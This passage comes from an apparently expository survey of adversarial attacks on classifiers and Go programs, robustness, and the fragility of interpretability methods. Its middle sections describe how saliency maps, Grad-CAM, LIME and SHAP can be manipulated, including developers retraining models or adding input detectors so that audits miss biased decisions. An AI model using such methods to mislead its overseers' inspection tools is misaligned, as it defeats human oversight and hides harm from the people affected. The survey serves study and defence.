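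The argument needs only a small change even if no attacker has ever used gradients. Its last premise requires harmful inputs to reach the classifier, however attackers find them. The phishing pages show that attackers submit inputs unlike the training data and that the model cannot classify some of them. Slightly perturbed inputs are one of many kinds of hostile input, and often not the most practical.

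How much this vulnerability matters depends on how the system is used. Nobody gains from a wrong label in a private photo album, so accuracy on similar photographs is nearly all the evidence the owner needs to trust the labels. A spam filter or fraud detector processes input every day from people who profit from its errors, so its accuracy on last year's data is weak evidence of how well it will perform against them.

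### Superhuman Go programs

Go offers a hard test of whether these errors will disappear as models become more capable. In this board game, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of their opponent's stones by enclosing them completely. The best programs play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they face a strong opponent throughout training.

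*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

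The first attack got a version of KataGo that did not look ahead to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo did not anticipate. The new attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

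The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Its strategy also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. These games show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have an error that an opponent can find with little effort and exploit repeatedly. They are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because there is no original input to alter slightly.

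*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions with the ring attack to its training. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo trained against it. They also built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods.

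Both kinds of extra training largely protected KataGo against the original attacker, while the vision transformer still lost 2.5 percent of games to it. None of the three defences withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. The search figures are the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
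| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 percent when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker still took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program, and training the one that made KataGo give away stones took 6 percent. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers substantially reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44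 percent, although Tseng and colleagues note that such a network was still vulnerable.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer said the same about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the board*. The variations differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a person who understands the trick. KataGo had trained on many examples and still had not learned the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, which suggests that training against a large enough collection might work. But finding each new attack took far more computation than training against it.

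Whether KataGo is trustworthy depends on what it is used for. It remains an excellent adviser for analysing ordinary games, but it would be a bad choice for a contest with prize money, open to anyone who has read about the ring attack.

### Human and machine errors

Organisations rely on people even though people make mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguises deceive human observers, and even computed perturbations sway people's choices slightly. If fallibility made someone untrustworthy, nobody could trust a border guard or a radiologist. So a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces would seem to deserve at least as much trust.

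That comparison is sound when errors occur by chance, but it leaves out three features of machine errors that matter to an attacker. The first is that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a disguise has a 1 percent chance of fooling each of 10,000 guards, independently of the others, it will get past about 100 of them. If all 10,000 entrances use copies of one model, a disguise that reliably fools one copy will fool them all. The traffic-sign tests suggest a limit to this effect, because attacks that fooled one car failed on the others, which presumably run different software. The danger from shared weaknesses is greatest when many organisations depend on the same model.

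Machine errors are also repeatable. A model with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, so an attack that works once will usually work again. A guard who has been fooled once may be suspicious the second time, and a Go player who has lost a ring of stones will watch for the same trick.

Finally, an attacker with a copy of the model, or enough queries, can test thousands of inputs in private and use only the one that works. An attacker could not try thousands of disguises on a human guard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* mentions a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because researchers cannot easily target one person's brain. People may therefore differ less from machines than they seem to, and may be protected mainly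 because nobody can copy their brains.

These features can also help defenders, who can search for errors before an attacker does, reproduce each one exactly, and install a correction on every copy at once. Organisations cannot correct their staff this way, but they have long experience of how people fail and have introduced second signatures and spot checks in response. Gilmer and colleagues observe that learned models can fail in ways that follow no historical pattern of human or software failure, and that these failures need not show up in test results. A lower average error rate therefore does not by itself justify replacing a person with a model in a role that somebody wants to subvert.

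### Would robustness be enough?

A network that resisted every small perturbation might still not sort images into categories as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, the classifiers' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2 to 62.3 percent at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The researchers looked for images on which two of these classifiers confidently disagreed:

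1. Choose two classifiers and assign each a different class, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. Use an image-generating network to produce candidate pictures.
3. Keep adjusting the generator's inputs until each classifier gives its own class a high probability.
4. Repeat the search from different starting points and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

Six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes gave 1,008 images. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. The images contained object-like shapes, although some were hard to describe.

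Each of the four classifiers matched individual participants' choices on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the images made to target it, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority judgement of the other participants matched the same choices 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so people largely agreed about what they saw.

Because of how the researchers selected the images, the four classifiers' rates of agreement with people had to average about 50 percent. The two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each participant's choice, and each classifier took part in the same number of pairs. The finding is that no classifier stood out. One could have matched people's choices more often while its rivals fell below 50 percent. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent.

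Images made without using the classifier under test give a fairer measure of the gap between classifiers and people. On these images, the four classifiers matched people's choices 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models on all 1,008 images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The experiment's design did not force this difference of 14 percentage points.

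Even so, the study does not estimate how often robust models and people disagree in everyday use. All the images came from a generator, covered only eight classes, and were chosen because robust models classified them differently. Other models trained in a similar way may also have trouble classifying them. Robust models and people would probably agree much more often on ordinary photographs of lions and race cars.

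The result still matters for trust because it concerns a contract that robustness training does not address. That training teaches a network to keep its answer within a small distance of real photographs, but does not directly teach it where "lion" should end and "race car" begin further away. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that even the most robust networks assign ordinary class names to far too many images. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 additional models, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one. A buyer who needs a model to classify images as people do would have to compare its answers with people's directly, on the kinds of image it will be used for.

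## Can explanations restore trust? Attacks on interpretability methods

Comparing a model's answers with people's shows where they differ, but not why. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that people who can see the reasons for a model's answers can catch its mistakes and decide when to trust it. If a program diagnoses flu and cites sneezing and a headache as evidence, a doctor can check them against medical knowledge. If it cites the patient's ID number, something went wrong in training, even if its test accuracy is high.

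Their experiments support this hope. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94.0 percent test accuracy, but scored only 57.3 percent on websites about the same subjects. Another, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 percent on the posts and 69.0 percent on the websites. Although the first had higher test accuracy, people who saw explanations of both were good at identifying the second as the better one, because the explanations showed that the first relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost entirely in posts about atheism.

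Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions, and three still did after seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The study included no good classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a model that deserved it. The newsgroup study is stronger evidence because people had to tell a better model from a worse one.

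### Saliency maps, integrated gradients and LIME

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps for deep networks from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. Attackers use the same kind of gradient. For the two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2), so the first pixel gets 60 percent of the importance and the second gets 40 percent.

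A gradient only describes very small changes, which can hide an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives x no credit for the output. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a neutral baseline, usually a black image, and gives each pixel value the score

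(value − baseline value) × average gradient on the straight line from the baseline to the image

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. But each pixel's score depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

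Reasonable methods can also disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from game theory gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and prove uniqueness under different sets of conditions.

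Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, needs only the model's outputs. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from the patches left visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

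Suppose a photograph has two patches, an animal and snow. The model's probability for "wolf" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.15 with only the animal and 0.10 with neither. The formula 0.10 + 0.75 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four results, and LIME highlights the snow because it has the larger coefficient.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

A saliency map is a function of the image, so an attacker can search for a small perturbation that changes it. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) did this with repeated gradient steps, much like PGD. Each step made the explanation less like the original, while keeping the network's label for the image the same. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changing pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. The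 attack worked on simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and used two main measures: the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that stayed in the top 1,000, and the correlation between the two rankings of all the pixels. Random changes of 8 levels reduced the average overlap to below 30 percent for all three methods. Computed perturbations did far more damage on both measures, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. The overlap figure exaggerates the effect of the random changes, which left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The computed perturbations moved the highlighted areas to other parts of the picture.

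Explanations that point to training examples were fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, again by up to 8 levels, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

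Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the false explanation in advance. Their attack minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h(x′) its explanation, t the target map and g the network's output. The constant γ sets the balance between matching the target and preserving the output. They gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". In tests of six explanation methods on 100 images each, the label never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

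### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these attacks geometrically. The images near the original that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move along the surface without changing the output. If the surface is flat, the gradient keeps its direction and the saliency map stays the same, but if it curves sharply, a short move can greatly change the gradient's direction and therefore the map.

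Suppose a two-pixel classifier's output depends only on the image's distance from the point (0.50, 0.50), so images with equal outputs form circles around that point. At (0.55, 0.50), the gradient points along the first pixel's axis, so a gradient-based explanation assigns all the importance to that pixel. At (0.50, 0.55), the output is the same, but the explanation assigns all the importance to the second pixel. An attacker can move the image from the first point to the second by changing each pixel by only 0.05, which turns the gradient by 90 degrees. On a circle ten times as large, a move of the same length would turn the gradient by only about 8 degrees.

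Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for gradients scaled to a length of 1,

change in the gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, or 20 for the small circle. The attacker moves 0.079 along it, so the limit is about 1.57. The actual change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), has length √2, or about 1.41.

In a ReLU network, these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore applies to networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function whose parameter β controls how sharply it bends. The limit on the change is proportional to β, so a smaller β makes the gradient provably harder to manipulate. The theorem does not prove that high curvature always makes an attack possible, but the experiments show that ordinary networks have enough curvature for attacks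 to succeed.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility of explanations to the number of pixels. Their simplest example is a score q(w · x), where q is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the pixels. They show that a small perturbation can change each pixel's importance by a proportion that grows with the number of pixels. However, this proportion is the same for every pixel, and their measure divides each importance map by its total, so the normalised map of this model never changes. An attack can change the normalised map only if the network combines several such functions.

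### Instability without an attacker

Explanations can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added random noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's probability for its predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and LIME's changed dramatically.

To compare methods, they divided the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs, and searched near each test input for the highest ratio. LIME was the least stable method on the digits, even though the search tried only 40 inputs for LIME and 200 for most of the others. They attribute LIME's instability to its use of a few large patches. On a photograph of a dog, the search found a nearly invisible change that moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but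 produced a very different saliency map. LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier, which fits the curvature account.

### Models built to mislead

Sometimes a model's developer has a reason to mislead. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the model so that its explanations no longer show it. The researchers altered explanations in this way by adding a term to the training loss that penalized explanations that differed from the ones they wanted.

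One version of the attack made explanations highlight the border of a photograph, whatever the photograph showed. The table gives results for Grad-CAM, an explanation method that produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The last column gives the share of 10,000 validation images whose new map was close enough to the false target to meet a threshold that Heo and colleagues set.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps successfully changed |
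|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Making explanations point to a particular wrong object was harder. In pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the researchers swapped the two objects' explanations about 95 percent of the time on VGG19 but at most 4 percent on DenseNet121.

The retrained networks might really have started to use the edge of the picture or other unimportant areas, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one network by disrupting pixels in order of importance. The pixels that mattered to the original network still mattered to the retrained one, while those highlighted by the new map mattered less than randomly chosen pixels. Retraining had therefore changed the explanation much more than the basis of the predictions.

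*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why explanations can be manipulated. Real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A model's outputs on that surface do not determine its gradient in directions that lead away from it. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every real image. The scores x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ are then identical on all real data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). A developer can therefore choose the saliency map without changing any prediction on real data.

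LIME does not use gradients, but a developer can exploit the artificial inputs it creates. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier with three parts. A detector judges whether an input looks like real data. If it does, a biased model makes the decision, and otherwise a harmless model does. LIME mostly queries the classifier with artificial inputs, so its explanations mostly describe the harmless model.

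They tested the attack on COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, with a biased model that used only race. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every held-out defendant, although the classifier made exactly the same decisions as the biased model. SHAP, a related method with weights based on game theory, was harder to fool. The irrelevant feature came first for 84 percent of defendants, and the classifier matched the biased model's decisions 91 percent of the time. The attack failed when its detector could not tell real inputs from artificial ones, and both methods then identified race as the most important feature. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to foil such attacks.

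A regulator could detect this classifier's bias without an explanation. Sorting its decisions on real defendants by race would reveal the bias immediately, because race determined almost all of those decisions. A subtler bias would be harder to find, but decisions on real cases would still be useful evidence, because the developer cannot disguise them without changing how the classifier treats people.

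### Detecting adversarial examples through explanations

If a model labels a normal photograph correctly for reasons people understand but mislabels an altered one for reasons they don't, the difference might expose the attack. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build AmI, which detects attacks on face recognition models. To find the neurons that respond to noses, they gave one face many different noses and noted which neurons' activations changed. They also put the same nose on many faces and noted which neurons' activations stayed the same. They classed neurons that passed both tests as nose neurons and repeated the procedure for other features.

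AmI runs a second copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the rest. If the two networks identify the face as different people, AmI flags the image. Tao and colleagues reported that it detected 94 percent of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91 percent of ordinary images.

Carlini (2019) replied in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract is the single word "No." Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, computed a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network without accounting for the detector, and then checked whether AmI flagged it. If it did, he tried another identity. The attack succeeded on every image, with a budget of 0.01 per pixel value and a median of 25 attempts.

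Carlini describes this as a detection rate of zero, but the result is compatible with the 94 percent reported in the original paper. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7 percent, so AmI would have caught roughly 97 percent of attempts. That helps if the attacker has to make each attempt on the real system, which could lock them out after a few failures, but not if they can test images on a private copy. Tao and colleagues gave no threat model, so it is unclear which case they meant.

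In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected that Carlini had used only the default value of a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens its chosen neurons. They could not reproduce the original results with that value either. AmI's detection rate for one patch attack was 19 percent instead of 97 percent, and they matched the published figures only by retuning the setting for each type of attack. With a value of 5 instead of 60, AmI detected all the examples it had previously missed.

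*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that at the new value AmI also flagged 4,948 of 5,385 images that the original network classified correctly, or 92 percent. These images came from attempted attacks, so the rate for ordinary photographs may differ. Even so, AmI's perfect score is not evidence that it can recognise an attack, because a detector that flags nearly everything will catch every attack.

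An attacker can also target the label and the explanation together. Heo and colleagues mention that Xinyang Zhang and others looked for adversarial examples whose explanations resemble those of ordinary images. A normal-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that an image is unaltered.

Sparse autoencoders, a newer interpretability tool, describe a language model's internal activity as a set of concepts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that these descriptions, too, are sensitive to small changes in the input.

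### Faithful explanations of unstable models

An unstable explanation can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at a single image. If two nearly identical images produce different maps, the maps may both be correct because the network's sensitivity changes sharply between the images. An engineer looking for faults would want to know about that change, which a steadier map would hide.

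Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept explanations that are as unstable as the model when the goal is debugging. But someone who wants to learn about the subject itself, such as which part of a scan indicates disease, needs the evidence that the model uses consistently across similar images. They suggest that an explanation for this purpose may have to be more stable than the model.

Smoothing provides this kind of stability. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead compute the explanation on a version of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, which takes only one forward and one backward pass. Both methods recovered the original explanations of manipulated images, and both were substantially harder to fool when the attacker targeted the smoothed explanation directly. Heo and colleagues also found SmoothGrad hard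 to fool by retraining the network. Producing convincing false maps lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the other explanation methods.

A smoothed explanation, however, no longer describes the exact function that produced the prediction. It describes the network's average behaviour around the image and may leave out the sensitivity that an adversarial example exploits. Changing the network avoids this mismatch. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trains networks so that their integrated gradients stay steadier when the input changes. This training helps against someone who alters the input, but not against a dishonest developer. Heo and colleagues manipulated the explanations of an adversarially trained network while keeping its accuracy under PGD attacks.

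### What an explanation needs to support warranted trust

An explanation can support warranted trust only if it would differ for a worse model. LIME's explanation of Slack and colleagues' classifier fails this test, because a model that judges people by race gets the same explanation as a harmless one. People also have to notice the difference and adjust their trust accordingly, as they did when they chose between the two newsgroup classifiers.

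The explanation also has to be faithful to the model. Heo and colleagues' check, which compares the effect of disrupting highlighted pixels with that of disrupting random ones, can expose a false map but is not conclusive. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that disrupting pixels creates unnatural images, so a model's score may fall because the images are unlike its training data. A buyer should therefore also test the explanation method on models whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with simple classifiers that used at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features on average.

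The requirements for an explanation depend on who could manipulate it. If outsiders can alter the input, the explanation should remain stable under attacks designed against the explanation method, within the same perturbation budget as the prediction. If the developer might gain from a misleading explanation, stability is not enough. An independent examiner needs access to the model, freedom to choose methods the developer cannot predict, and real cases on which to check the model's decisions directly.

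Even an explanation that meets all these conditions applies only to the input it explains. It may correctly show that a network recognised a stop sign by its shape and lettering, but the car's owner still has to test whether a few stickers would change the network's answer.

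## What the inside of a network reveals about its vulnerability

Besides explaining single predictions, researchers have looked inside networks to find out why they are vulnerable. This work began with the unexpected observation that image classifiers trained to resist attacks are easier for people to interpret.

### Readable gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as an image. It looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other features that matter to people, even though the researchers had only scaled and clipped the values. They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks that allowed much larger perturbations than in training. These attacks produced noisy copies of the original images when run against a standard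 network, but images that often looked like members of another class when run against a robust one. Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory".

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to illustrate why robustness may reduce accuracy. Each input has one strong value, +1 or −1, that matches the class 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak values. Each weak value averages 0.03 in the direction of the correct class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak value is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. Standard training therefore favours the weak values. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong value,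 so a robust classifier has to rely on it, which limits accuracy to 95 percent. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy on such data has a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent.

People ignore small changes to an image, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should rely on patterns closer to the ones people use.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the last hidden layer, whose outputs the network combines into class scores. They altered one photograph until its outputs at this layer almost exactly matched those of a second photograph. With a standard network, the altered photograph still looked like the original. With an adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the second photograph, even when that photograph belonged to a class missing from the training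 data.

Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to maximise one output of this layer. With the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, from both photographs and pure noise. People could not interpret most of the patterns produced with the standard network.

Other work suggests that the link between readable gradients and robustness is fairly general. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found readable gradients under randomised smoothing too. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the reverse and found that training classifiers to have readable gradients made them more robust.

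However, more robustness does not always make gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares networks' gradients with an independent estimate of the direction that makes an image more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that claims that robust networks resemble human vision are based mostly on pictures of the networks' internal representations.

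### Directions, superposition and interference

Readable gradients show that adversarial training changes what a network represents, but they don't show how it does so. The outputs of a layer's neurons, called its activations, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers assume that each property a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the activations move further in that direction the more strongly the property is present. They call such a property a feature. Ilyas and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any function of the image.

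A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this, an arrangement known as superposition. Its cost is interference, because a feature that is present also registers slightly as other features. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

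aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

In one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, five features shared two dimensions, their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so if one feature has a strength of 1, each of its neighbours has a reading of 0.31 even when it is absent. A network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading is 0.62, and the subtraction removes only half of the error. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two neighbours are then rarely present together.

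An attacker can create these coincidences deliberately. Suppose a target feature overlaps 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.02. The target's reading would rise by only 0.02 without overlap, but each of the other features adds another 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, for a total of 0.02 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.12. Of that increase, 0.1 comes from features that may have nothing to do with the target.

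Many small effects also add up in Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument. Superposition adds a reason for a network to have so many small sensitivities. How much superposition helps the attacker depends on the norm used to limit the change to the features. A limit of 0.02 per feature is an L∞ limit, and under it the overlaps make the attack six times as effective as it would be without them. Under a limit on the L2 length of the change, the best attack is only √1.5, or about 1.22, times as effective.

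### Changing superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's L2 norm. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

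*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, extends these experiments. Their toy network is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The attacker may change the input by 10 percent of the average input's L2 length to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible.

In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature being present in every input to each being present in 10 percent of inputs. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs with opposite directions. This may be because a feature can only push the reading of its opposite below zero, and the network sets negative readings to zero.

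In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis reversed the intervention by training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This training made the networks less vulnerable and also reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity.

The first experiment changes the data as well as the amount of superposition, which weakens the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should by itself make a network look more robust, so the true effect is probably larger than they measured. The second experiment avoids this problem, and superposition and vulnerability still rose and fell together. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. The toy task also has no classes, so a successful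 attack produces a poor reconstruction instead of a wrong label.

### Sparse autoencoders and a real image network

Researchers know the features of a toy network because they chose them. In a real network they have to find them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that takes the activations x of a layer and computes a longer list z, in which most entries are zero. It then reconstructs the activations by adding up one learned direction per entry, each multiplied by the entry's value. Training minimises

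‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where x′ is the reconstruction and λ controls the penalty that pushes entries towards zero. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries. If the method works, each entry of z corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that were trained either normally or adversarially at one of three L2 budgets. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis treat low reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, and they have no hypothesis for what else could lower it. One possibility is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

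This evidence also tests the relationship in only one direction. Training changed ResNet18's robustness, and the proxy for superposition changed with it, but Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed too.

### Predicting attacks from interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial classification task. Each input contains one or more values for every class, and the correct class is the one whose values have the largest sum, so it can be computed for any input, including an altered one. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then scores the classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while leaving the correct class the same.

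When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the classes' directions were at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew while the number of dimensions stayed fixed. These results are good evidence that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best L2 attack for raising the score of class k relative to class j. It is proportional to

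Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). This agreement is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The formula is the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD follows in any linear network, with or without superposition.

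The experiments on transfer test the theory better. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and varied which classes' values tended to appear together:

| Classes whose values appear together | Arrangement of class directions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differs between networks | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | Partly the same | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring of all classes | Nearly the same | 98% |

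Two networks may thus represent the same features and still resist each other's adversarial examples, if they arrange the features differently.

To test image classifiers, the researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they took the eight classes that were neither the original nor the target and compared the attack's effect on their scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

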